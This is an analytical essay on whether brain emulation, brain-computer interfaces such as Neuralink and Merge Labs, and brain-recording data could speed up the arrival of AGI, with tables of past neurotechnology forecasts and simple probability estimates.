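Researchers can use a complete map without understanding it by emulating the system it describes. The wiring map of the MOS 6502 explained very little, but it let Jonas and Kording run the chip's games. Supporters of whole brain emulation hope to run a person's mind in the same way from a scan of their brain. A successful emulation of a human brain would be a form of AGI.

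In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) points out a problem for anyone who hopes that emulations will come before other kinds of AGI. Scientists have to get nearly everything about the brain right to emulate a particular person, but they need only the parts that make people intelligent to build AGI. For example, if researchers working towards emulation figured out the algorithm used by cortical columns, small groups of neurons that repeat across the cortex, an AI company could run it on ordinary computers straight away, while the emulation project still had most of a brain left to scan.

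Work on emulation might speed up the development of an AI that borrows the brain's learning methods without human values. This matters to people who see emulation as a safer route because an emulated person would have those values. The microprocessor test suggests that the danger is smaller than it sounds, since a team can map and run a system without learning its methods. But emulation also requires accurate models of how neurons change as they learn, so a team that managed it would very likely discover something useful for AI.

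In any case, emulation is a long way off. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay based on the emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates what a human brain would need:

| | Today | A human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | A million neurons about 20 times a second, in animals | 86 billion neurons 200 times a second |
| Mapping the wiring | About $1,000 per neuron in rodents, for proofreading alone | About 1 cent per neuron, for a map that costs around $1 billion |
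| Running the model | 14,000 graphics processors ran a crude model at 1/120 of real speed | About 20,000 processors for the simplest model neurons, which would still spend most of their time moving data |

The requirement in the first row is the hardest to meet because it is 860,000 times the current rate. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover only half of them and last a few minutes. Schons does not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron soon, but hopes that scientists will learn to infer activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, an idea that is still speculative.

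The crude model in the last row, from Fudan University in China, took some ten hours to simulate about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons. Its wiring was largely guessed from an MRI scan. Available computing power is therefore closer than available data to what emulation needs.

Progress in mapping the brain's wiring is the most encouraging part. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Scientists can swell brain tissue so that its fibres are easier to see, and they can label neurons with distinct colours. An AI tool from Google cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80. A human brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so by simple extrapolation the first map of one would cost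 about $100 billion.

Schons's optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human budget is lower than the extrapolated cost of the map, so it presumably relies on prices continuing to fall. Schons warns that the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The first emulations would combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of a particular person.

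Even the optimistic date is about twenty years after the date by which Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work involves handling tissue, and the chemical steps can't be hurried. Shulman is more hopeful that advanced AI could develop emulation quickly, and suggests it as a promising project for early AGI, which would mean that AGI came first.

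## Neuralink, Merge Labs and the plan to link people with AI

The enhancement route would bring AGI closer by making people more capable, including the people who build AI. Two well-funded companies hope to link brains with AI, an idea that Silicon Valley calls "the Merge". Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, inserts electrodes into the brain. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, plans to use ultrasound instead. Neuralink's implant works, but only disabled people have it, and neither company has reported improving a healthy person's thinking.

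### What Neuralink has built

Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*. A surgeon removes a circle of skull, and a robot sews very fine electrode threads into the motor cortex. When the participant thinks about moving a cursor, software translates the neurons' activity into a command, which the implant sends wirelessly to a computer.

The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and used to control a computer with a stick in his mouth. He received his implant in January 2024. Within weeks, some of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain, and Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports that his control of the cursor got worse. According to R&D World, Neuralink restored the lost control by changing the software.

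Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures on later participants. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Neuralink also reports no serious adverse events caused by the device.

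These are excellent results for people who cannot move their hands, but for a healthy researcher the implant would be roughly as good as a computer mouse.

Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had 21 participants. By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had let it start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that the company has not said how large the trial will be or when it will end.

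### What Merge Labs plans

Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Core Memory interviewed the other founders for *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. The founders want to reach far more of the brain than electrodes can, without implanting any hard device. They plan to use proteins that would make neurons' activity easier to detect with ultrasound.

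Ultrasound alone can measure brain activity indirectly, by bouncing sound waves off moving blood cells. Like fMRI, this relies on slow changes in the blood. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, says the method therefore cannot read a person's intentions in real time. The proteins are supposed to solve this by signalling the activity of the neurons themselves.

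Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, two of the founders, previously developed ultrasound devices for imaging patients' brains. Norman says ultrasound can see many centimetres into the brain with a resolution of 100 microns, or a tenth of a millimetre. The physics of sound makes this hard to achieve from outside the head. A device cannot normally resolve details much smaller than the wavelength, which is:

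wavelength = speed of sound ÷ frequency

Sound travels through the brain at about 1,500 metres per second, so a wavelength of 0.1 millimetres needs a frequency of 15 megahertz. The skull blocks most sound at that frequency. At 0.5 megahertz, which passes through bone much better, the wavelength is 3 millimetres.

This may be why the first Merge device might sit under the skull, on the brain's outer membrane, with an external version coming later if at all. That would spare the brain tissue but still require surgery. The proteins are an even bigger problem because they would probably need a gene therapy, and Core Memory notes that no current one could spread widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

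Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years" (Observer, *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, 2026). In September 2026 it licensed ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network for research and development (Butterfly Network, 2026). A rival, Bridge Neurotech, was recruiting volunteers for its first human study in October. Volunteers can be healthy adults or people who have had part of the skull replaced with certain implants (Constantin, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, 2026). Bridge's founder, Will Biederman, estimates that only about a hundred people have ever received an implanted BCI.

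Merge's backers present BCIs as a way for people to use AI, and do not argue that BCIs will bring AGI sooner. Alex Blania, another co-founder, thinks AGI may arrive very soon and wants a device that helps people make use of it. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI calls BCIs a natural way to interact with AI and expects AI to speed up Merge's research.

### Writing to the brain

Reading a researcher's brain would at best replace the keyboard. To improve the thinking itself, a device would probably have to change brain activity, which is much harder to do precisely. There are several ways to do it:

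| Method | What it affects | Typical precision | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric current from an implanted electrode | Neurons near the tip and fibres passing by | Tenths of a millimetre or more | Patients and animals |
| Light, after gene delivery (optogenetics) | Only the cells with the new gene | Single neurons at best | Mostly animals; a few blind people, in the eye |
| Focused ultrasound through the skull | All the cells at the focus | A few millimetres | Patients and volunteers |
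| Focused ultrasound, after gene delivery (sonogenetics) | Mainly the cells with the new gene | Depends on the focus and the gene delivery | Animals |

For an electrode, a common rule of thumb relates the current I to the distance r at which it can still make a neuron fire:

I = K × r<sup>2</sup>

K varies a lot between neurons, but 1,000 microamps per square millimetre is typical. At that value, a current of 20 microamps reaches about 0.14 millimetres. A sphere of that radius would contain roughly 1,000 neurons at the density MICrONS found in mouse cortex. Not all of them would fire, but the current can also excite fibres from neurons much further away. A thousand electrodes therefore cannot activate a thousand chosen neurons without also activating others.

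Optogenetics is far more selective. Researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash of light makes those neurons fire. In mice, they can aim lasers at individual neurons. But the method needs genetic modification, and light does not travel far through brain tissue. Sonogenetics would replace the light with sound, which travels much further. Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* describes the technique as moving from laboratory papers towards commercial use.

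The best results in people so far involve restoring or adjusting a function. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp can now sell a device in Europe that restores some sight, though it works in the eye and not in the brain. Neuralink's Blindsight implant would send a camera's signal straight to the visual cortex. The main evidence for it comes from a monkey, which looked towards an artificial visual stimulus in at least two-thirds of trials, according to Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos está*. Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first Blindsight implant would come "soon", but Neuralink has not tested it in people. IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* points out that the infrared and radar vision Musk talks about is something he hopes later versions will have, not something the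 device can do.

NYU Langone Health's *Gentle Brain Ultrasound May Help Ease Delusions in Schizophrenia* (2026) describes a trial in which ten patients each had one real and one sham session, a week apart. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew which was which. The real session aimed sound waves at a deep brain region for ten minutes. Delusion scores fell by 1.2 points on average after the real session and rose by 0.4 after the sham. If larger trials confirm the result, this would be a useful treatment, but it only turns a circuit's activity up or down.

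To add an idea to someone's mind, a device would have to produce the particular pattern of activity that represents that idea in that person's brain. Nobody knows how to find such a pattern, let alone produce it.

### What stimulation reveals about causes

Stimulation could also help the reverse-engineering route, because it shows what causes what. Suppose neurons A and B each fire half the time, and B fires in 90% of the moments when A does but in only 10% of the others. A may make B fire, or an unrecorded third neuron, C, may drive both. More recordings of A and B would make the 90% figure more exact, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

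A researcher who makes A fire at random moments can tell the difference:

| Explanation | B fires when A fires naturally | B fires when the researcher makes A fire |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 90% | 90% |
| C drives both | 90% | 50% |

Statisticians write the first quantity as P(B | A) and the second as P(B | do(A)). A model trained only on recordings learns the first, so it could predict brain activity very well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone silenced A. An engineer who wants to copy a circuit needs to know the difference, because copying the correlation would not reproduce the mechanism. The test requires precise stimulation, since the result is ambiguous again if the electrode makes C fire along with A.

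Researchers can also let a deep network choose the stimulation. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) did this with pictures instead of current. They recorded from 107 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in three macaques, and fitted a deep image network to predict how each site would respond to a picture. A program then adjusted the pixels of new pictures to maximize the predicted response of a chosen site. When the monkeys looked at these pictures, the neurons responded about 40% more strongly on average than to natural pictures. The team also partly succeeded in activating one site while keeping others quiet.

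That is a much harder test for a brain model than predicting how neurons respond to ordinary pictures, because a model that had learned only superficial correlations would probably have produced pictures that didn't affect the neurons as intended. But it doesn't test how neurons affect each other. To learn that, researchers need to stimulate neurons directly, which they can do precisely only in animals.

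Even good causal data may not reveal the brain's methods. Jonas and Kording ran causal experiments on the microprocessor by disabling its transistors one at a time, and the results wrongly suggested that some transistors were specialised for particular games. None of the brain imitation experiments has trained a network to respond to stimulation as a brain does, so it is unknown whether this would improve AI.

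### Bostrom's objections

Proponents of enhancement hope that a BCI could extend human thinking, as writing and computers did. A researcher might recall any paper as easily as a childhood memory, or keep fifty steps of an argument in mind at once. A few hundred AI researchers with these abilities might find ideas years earlier than anyone would otherwise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt the benefits of brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. Faster input would not help people think much faster unless the parts of the brain that process it also improved. Those parts make up most of the brain,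 so Bostrom concluded that people would need a "whole brain prosthesis", which amounts to AGI.

Shulman also thinks human thinking speed is a greater limit than communication bandwidth. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a researcher spends a share p of working time moving information to and from a computer, and an implant makes that part s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

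Suppose p is 20%, which seems high for someone who also has to think, attend meetings and wait for experiments. An implant that made this part ten times as fast would make the researcher about 22% faster overall. Even an infinitely fast connection would make them only 25% faster. A device that doubled the speed of thinking would be far more valuable, but no company has a design for one.

Shulman doubts that BCIs can raise adult intelligence much, because many differences in ability between people arise early in the brain's development, for example through genes that are active then. A device used in adulthood comes too late to change that development. Genetic engineering could act early enough, but the children would take decades to grow up.

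This is good evidence that adjusting an adult brain won't turn an average researcher into an exceptional one. It is weaker evidence against giving an adult a new ability. Literacy lets people do things that no illiterate genius could, and adults can learn to read. The question is whether an implant could add an ability of that kind that a screen couldn't, since otherwise the surgery wouldn't be worthwhile.

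### A network as an extension of the brain

A proposal on the forum LessWrong tries to meet Bostrom's objection by building the extra machinery as well as the connection. It works like this:

1. Surgeons implant electrodes that can both record and stimulate.
2. A computer trains an artificial network to predict the brain's next activity from its recent activity.
3. The electrodes write the network's predictions back into the brain.
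4. The brain gradually learns to use them, just as it uses signals from its own regions.

The writers took inspiration from the cerebellum, which they describe as predicting activity in other parts of the brain. The skull limits the size of a human brain but not of an artificial network, which could also run some steps of a calculation up to 100 times as fast as neurons can. A later post on the same forum expresses the hope that such a network could act like extra cortex and hold far more in working memory.

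Bostrom considered whether a brain might learn to use an implant, and asked why the same information couldn't go to the eyes as a picture. The proposal's partial answer is that a screen can show a researcher new information but can't read the half-formed thoughts that the network is supposed to extend. The network would have to read those thoughts directly, and could then respond before the researcher had put them into words.

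But the plan depends on several things that nobody has shown. The first is enough data. The writers assume 3,000 recorded neurons and 10 yes-or-no readings a second from each, and want as many bits as there were in GPT-3's training text:

5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 30,000 bits per second ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds

They convert this to 17 years, but the correct figure is a little over five. With one neuron for each of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's implant, it would take about 15 years. Starting with a network already trained on other data might shorten this, although recordings from other brains have so far been of limited help to decoders.

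The second problem is learning. In an artificial network, backpropagation can adjust both sides of a connection together. Nobody can send those corrections into a brain, which has to adapt by its own rules. Adults can learn to interpret new signals, but slowly. Users of a wristband that turns sound into vibrations, for example, took a month to distinguish three sounds with 70% accuracy. The later post, which reports no experiment, is more optimistic and predicts integration in less than a year, perhaps with drugs that make the adult brain as adaptable as an infant's.

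The original proposal includes a cheap first test without surgery. A researcher could connect a main artificial network to a helper network through a small number of units and see how many connections it takes for the helper to improve the main network's performance. If even thousands of connections made little difference, the case for trying this in a brain would be much weaker.

If the scheme worked, most of the extra thinking would happen in the artificial network. To help with original research across many subjects, that network would need many of the abilities of an AGI. The technology is meant to be ready before AGI, but a network with those abilities could probably do much of the research by itself.

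Another possibility is linking researchers to each other. A commenter on the same forum asks why nobody proposes wiring brains together to form a collective intelligence. Bostrom would answer that each person's brain represents ideas in its own format. A network would have to translate between these formats, which language already does, slowly but well. The decoders trained on many monkeys transferred poorly from one brain to another even for simple arm movements, and ideas are surely harder.

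### Competing with AI agents

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav collects arguments on whether BCIs could help make AI safe, and concludes that most proposals for merging with AI amount to faster interaction, since a person at a keyboard could do the same things more slowly. A BCI that made someone twice as fast would give a fixed advantage, which would disappear once AI became twice as capable.

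The size of that advantage is easy to express in time. If AI's contribution doubles every d years, a one-off improvement by a factor of k is worth:

d × log<sub>2</sub>(k) years

If d is one year, an implant that doubled researchers' output would be worth a year of AI progress, and the 22% speed-up above would be worth between three and four months. That would be a real gain if the implant were available today, but a company would need many years to develop one and show that it was safe for healthy people.

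niplav also warns that BCIs would help researchers who make AI more capable as much as those who make it safer. For someone worried about safety, this is an argument against BCIs. For the question of whether BCIs could bring AGI closer, it is a point in their favour, because better AI researchers would presumably build AGI sooner.

But AI agents already do what enhancement is meant to do. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. As a made-up example, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers. If implants doubled the output of 30 of them, about as many people as Neuralink has implanted in nearly three years, the laboratory's output would rise by 3%. If agents saved every researcher a tenth of their time, output would rise by about 11%. The laboratory could also run more agents by buying more computing power, and give everyone a better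 version on the day it came out.

A supporter could reply that implants and agents would work well together. As agents do more of the routine work, researchers spend more of their time choosing problems and judging results, so better human judgement becomes more valuable. This is plausible while people are still better than AI at those tasks. But niplav points out that once AI surpasses people at most of the work, the human slows the team down, and teams of AI alone may overtake mixed teams. Shulman expects the enhancements now on offer to let people keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months.

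Shulman sees a more important use for BCIs in diplomacy. If a device could show whether someone was lying, American and Chinese leaders might use it to prove they were telling the truth about a treaty on AGI. If the treaty limited AGI development, BCIs would help delay AGI.

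## The record of neurotechnology forecasts

Many arguments that BCIs will bring AGI closer rely on devices that do not exist yet. *WBE and DRL*, by Gwern, mentions that starspawn0 often cited the work of Mary Lou Jepsen, an engineer who in 2017 expected telepathy within about eight years. Critics object that neurotechnology forecasts have a poor record, which anyone can check when a forecast gave a deadline.

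### Eleven dated forecasts

The forecasts in the first nine rows are well known or come from people and agencies whose plans shaped the field. They are not a random sample, and famous forecasts tend to be bold, which makes them more likely to fail. To make the comparison fairer, the last two rows come from a search for forecasts that came true or were too cautious.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
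|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist, 2007 | Brain-enhancing robots in the bloodstream "in a couple of decades" | About 2027 | Nothing close in people |
| Henry Markram, neuroscientist, 2009 | Building a human brain: "we can do it in 10 years" | 2019 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2014 | In 20 years "we'll have nanobots" that connect the brain to the cloud | 2034 | Open |
| DARPA, the US military's research agency, 2016 | Recording "one million neurons simultaneously in only four years" | About 2020 | Missed |
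| Regina Dugan, Facebook, April 2017 | Typing 100 words per minute by thought, without an implant, within "a few years' time" | About 2021 | Facebook gave up in July 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Neuralink, April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries "in about four years" | 2021 | Missed; still not on sale |
| Musk, April 2017 | A device "usable by people with no disability" in eight to ten years | 2025–2027 | Only disabled people have one |
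| Mary Lou Jepsen, Openwater, July 2017 | "probably eight years until telepathy" | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, November 2022 | Neuralink's first human implant "in about six months" | Mid-2023 | Happened in January 2024 |
| Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, 2011 | Recording about 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years | 2026 | Came true |
| Kording, 2016 | At the current pace, "We'll all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain" | Our lifetimes | Too cautious |

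Markram made his forecast at a TED conference in Oxford, and Musk gave both 2017 dates to the blogger Tim Urban. IoT World Today's *Facebook Envisions Using Brain Waves to Type Words* (2017) quotes Dugan's deadline, and Slashdot's *Former Oculus Exec Predicts Telepathy Within 10 Years* repeats what Jepsen told CNBC. Two of the quotations are journalists' wording. O'Keefe paraphrased Kurzweil in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (2007), and the description of DARPA's goal comes from an MIT Technology Review article that Caltech reposted.

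The deadlines for six of the bold forecasts have passed, and all six failed. But six hand-picked cases can't establish a failure rate, especially when two come from Musk. Facebook and DARPA were also announcing goals, and an organisation may set a goal it expects to miss because ambitious goals attract money and staff. Michael Roukes, a Caltech physicist who planned to apply for the DARPA funding, called its schedule "extremely aggressive" but said he understood the approach.

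Kording's remark was conditional too, since he was arguing for faster tools, which have since arrived. Imaging can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, although it detects each spike less precisely than an electrode does. In the same article, Kording estimated that an "awesome" prosthetic device would need at least 1,000 times more neurons than the 200 to 300 that volunteers' implants were then recording, or at least 200,000. He was thinking of movement, and nobody has yet built an artificial arm that can play the piano. But for speech the estimate would have been far too high, given what the man with ALS can do with 256 electrodes.

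### Late implants and abandoned wearables

For AI, it matters that Neuralink's implant was late but exists, while Facebook and Openwater, which both wanted to avoid surgery, dropped or postponed the ability they had promised. What Musk said would take six months took 14, and the product he expected in four years has still not arrived after more than nine.

Scientific American's *Facebook Launches "Moon Shot" Effort to Decode Speech Direct from the Brain* describes how Facebook's device was supposed to work. The device would shine laser light through the skull and detect only the photons that had scattered a few times, because the path of light that scatters more is too hard to trace. Dugan said the sensors needed millimetre resolution and about 300 samples a second. Facebook had recruited at least 60 scientists and engineers, and expected to know within two years what technology it needed.

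Four years later, Facebook had a wearable prototype that used near-infrared light to measure oxygen in the blood. Like fMRI, this method tracks changes that take seconds, so it was a poor way to follow speech. In *BCI milestone* (2021), the company announced it would stop working on silent speech and concentrate on wristbands that detect the electrical signals controlling the hand. Mark Chevillet, who had led the research, said consumer use of head-worn devices was "still a very long way out", according to The Information.

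In the same announcement, Facebook celebrated a study it had helped fund at the University of California, San Francisco. A man who could barely speak after a series of strokes had produced words on a screen by trying to say them, using electrodes on the surface of his brain. When Facebook announced its plan in 2017, the fastest brain-typing systems managed about three to eight words per minute. By 2023, the woman with ALS had reached 62. A forecast of a tenfold improvement within six years would have been roughly right if it had specified an implant.

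Openwater's history is similar. Jepsen wanted to use infrared light to fit the abilities of an MRI scanner into a ski hat. Daily Express' *Hold that thought! Telepathy less than DECADE away* reported that the company hoped to have early prototypes the following year. By the 2025 deadline, Openwater presented itself as a medical company. DAIC's *UK Researchers to Study Stroke Recovery with Openwater’s Open-Motion Device* (2025) describes a wearable that tracks blood flow, which the University of Birmingham planned to use in a trial with stroke patients. The device can't transmit thoughts, though it may well help patients.

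This pattern makes the training-data route less promising, because that route needs recordings from large numbers of people. Implants have improved roughly as optimists might have expected, though more slowly, and few people will have one. The forecasts that failed completely were about devices that millions could wear.

*AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kurzweil will advise Subsense, which is also trying to avoid surgery. The company wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense has raised $27 million and is running some experiments on mice, but the cap it showed in September 2026 was a non-working mock-up. The company plans to develop medical uses before a consumer product, so even if the method succeeds, a version for the general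 public by 2034 looks unlikely.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram's forecast had the most public money behind it. When he made it, he was running the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which built detailed simulations of small pieces of rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme that grew out of this work and cost about €600 million. Markram led it at first, and simulating the human brain was its best-known aim.

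Many neuroscientists thought the Human Brain Project's aim of simulating a human brain was premature, because nobody had the data to set the simulation's parameters. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management. The project replaced its leadership structure the next year and put more effort into brain atlases, computing tools and shared data. It ended in 2023 with useful results in those areas but no working simulation of a human brain.

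Judged by number of neurons alone, Markram was arguably only five years out, since the Fudan University model of 2024 had as many as a human brain. The model resembled a human brain in very little else. Schons points out that its simulated neurons had an average of 600 synapses each, five to ten times fewer than real ones. "Building a human brain" could mean anything from matching its number of neurons to making a computer that thinks like a person, so a useful forecast has to specify what the simulation should be able to do.

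Schons's own forecast, the late 2040s, is more careful than Markram's. Schons assumes that scientists will first emulate a much smaller brain, such as a fruit fly's, and allows for decades of delay. This makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, but it also shows how little anyone knows about the date.

### Extrapolating a measured trend

A forecaster can also extrapolate from past progress instead of trusting the people who build the devices. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, did this for the number of neurons that scientists could record at once. Using 56 studies from about five decades, they found that the number had doubled every 7.4 years. The largest recordings of their time stayed close to this exponential trend.

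Their forecast of 1,000 neurons within about 15 years followed from that line. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that the forecast has largely held, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. It required only about two more doublings, so it was much easier to meet than the other forecasts.

The same method gives a discouraging answer for the whole human brain. If N₀ is the number of neurons recorded now, N is the target and T is the doubling time, then:

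years needed = T × log<sub>2</sub>(N / N₀)

Going from recording 1,000 neurons to recording 86 billion takes log<sub>2</sub>(86,000,000), or about 26 doublings. At 7.4 years each, that is 195 years. Stevenson and Kording estimated 220 years because they started from the smaller recordings of 2011 and rounded the number of neurons in the brain up to 100 billion.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) argued that progress was speeding up and fitted a curve whose doubling time shrinks over the decades. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* used a language model to find more studies and fitted only the studies since 1990.

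| Estimate for electrodes | Doubling time | Years from 1,000 to 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 195 |
| Stevenson's later update | 6 years | 158 |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, studies since 1990 | 5.2 years | 137 |
| xcorr's accelerating curve, if its 2021 rate stayed fixed | 3.6 years | 95 |

These estimates rely on much of the same data but differ by a century, mostly because of choices about which years to include and how to fit the curve. Stevenson redid xcorr's analysis with slightly different models and got doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years. These choices matter less over the next ten years, in which the slowest rate in the table would multiply the number of recorded neurons by 2.6 and the fastest by 6.9.

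Optical methods have grown much faster. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimates that the number of neurons they record doubles every 1.6 years. It forecasts optical recordings of 10 million neurons by 2035, when electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons should be commonplace. If the number doubled every 1.6 years from today's one million, it would reach 86 billion in about 26 years.

That figure isn't a realistic forecast for people, because such imaging is not yet viable in humans. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse is between two decades and a century away, and a human brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to slow progress somewhere above 100 million neurons, and they call reaching that number a key challenge for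 the coming decade.

The trend's neuron counts are also hard to compare. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) cautions that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. A microscope that takes a few pictures a second and a probe that detects every spike can both count as recording 1,000 neurons. Nearly all the records also come from animals, and progress in people does not follow the curve for mice. The best human implants recorded 200 to 300 neurons in 2016, and the man with ALS received 256 electrodes in 2023. Neuralink's implant improves on this with 1,024 electrodes.

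Norman of Merge Labs has used the 7.4-year trend to argue that electrodes "struggle to scale quickly". Even starting from an optimistic 10,000 neurons, it would take about 170 years to reach the whole human brain. As a founder of an ultrasound company, Norman has a commercial reason to stress the weakness of electrodes, but the arithmetic is correct.

### Why AI may not need every neuron

Whole brain emulation might require data on nearly every neuron, but the other ways of using brain data might not. Brain-tuning improved small speech models using fMRI data, even though fMRI can't detect single neurons. According to xcorr, scientists may be able to understand most of what the brain does with data on far fewer than all of its neurons.

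Urai and colleagues review evidence that the activity of different neurons often rises and falls together, so a few shared patterns can account for much of it. In one experiment on a monkey's visual cortex, a program could predict the animal's choices from the single strongest pattern almost as well as from all the recorded neurons. In a leech, the combined activity of about 150 neurons revealed whether the animal would swim or crawl before any single neuron did. If 1,000 neurons follow ten patterns, a researcher may be able to work out the patterns from a small sample of the neurons.

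But those animals were choosing between a few options, and a simple task may produce simple patterns. Urai and colleagues also cite theoretical work and recordings from the visual cortex which suggest that the brain needs many dimensions for richer tasks, which presumably include designing an experiment or writing a proof. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* (2017) quotes the neuroscientist Byron Yu asking whether a subset of neurons can reveal what the larger network is doing. The question still has no general answer. Urai and colleagues sensibly propose testing this by taking a nearly complete recording from a worm or a young zebrafish, hiding more and more of the neurons, and seeing what is lost.

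If a sample is enough, the trend in neuron counts stops being the main obstacle, but it also stops being a reason for optimism. Stevenson and Kording found that when a model uses some neurons to predict the spikes of another, its accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded:

accuracy = a + b × log<sub>2</sub>(N)

Here a and b are fitted constants. If N doubles every 7.4 years, accuracy rises by the same amount, b, every 7.4 years. Exponential growth in N therefore produces only linear growth in accuracy, and Stevenson and Kording expected accuracy to level off once recordings captured most of a neuron's inputs. Comparisons with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, can mislead readers about how quickly recording more neurons will improve predictions.

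### From a device forecast to an AI forecast

Suppose that Jepsen had been right and millions of people now wore hats that recorded their brains in detail. The training-data route would still need the other four steps to hold. If p<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the first step, and each later p is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones hold, the probability of the whole route is:

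P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub> × p<sub>5</sub>

The five steps are that (1) brain recordings hold hidden information, (2) devices collect enough of it, (3) neural networks can learn from it, (4) it is more useful than what the same money would buy elsewhere, and (5) it arrives before AGI. The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

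| Assumptions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 70% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 1.0% |
| The device is certain | 70% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 2.5% |
| AGI comes late | 70% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 2.7% |
| The device is certain and AGI comes late | 70% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 6.7% |
| Optimist | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| Sceptic | 50% | 20% | 40% | 5% | 10% | 0.02% |

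In the middle case, a perfect forecast about the device raises the probability of the whole route from 1% to only 2.5%. Raising the probability of step 4 from 20% to 50% would have the same effect. The experiments so far are most discouraging about that step, because a text model's activity improved speech models about as much as brain recordings did.

A supporter could fairly object that almost any plan looks hopeless if someone divides it into enough steps. This happens when people estimate each step separately and forget that success at one makes the others more likely. Imagine a 20% chance that brain signals turn out to be unusually rich and easy to read, in which case each of the first four steps has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. Averaged over both possibilities, every step has a 42% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 3%. The correct calculation is:

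0.2 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.8 × 0.3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.14

The real probability is therefore about 14%, more than four times the naive answer.

Correlation can also lower the route's chance of success. Better AI helps researchers build devices and decode recordings, but it also brings AGI closer, so a good device may arrive too late. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. With fast progress, the device step has an 80% chance and the timing step 10%. With slow progress, the chances are 20% and 80%. The averages are 50% and 45%, which multiply to 22.5%, but the chance that both steps hold is only 12%.

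The calculation leaves out the reverse-engineering and enhancement routes, which have their own chances of success. It also treats success as all or nothing, although brain data might bring AGI forward by a week or by ten years.

### How much time AGI leaves for BCIs

The timing step depends on AGI forecasts, which differ by about twenty years. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. According to Digg, Shane Legg said on 25 November that the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 was over 50%, and gave a provisional estimate of 65%.

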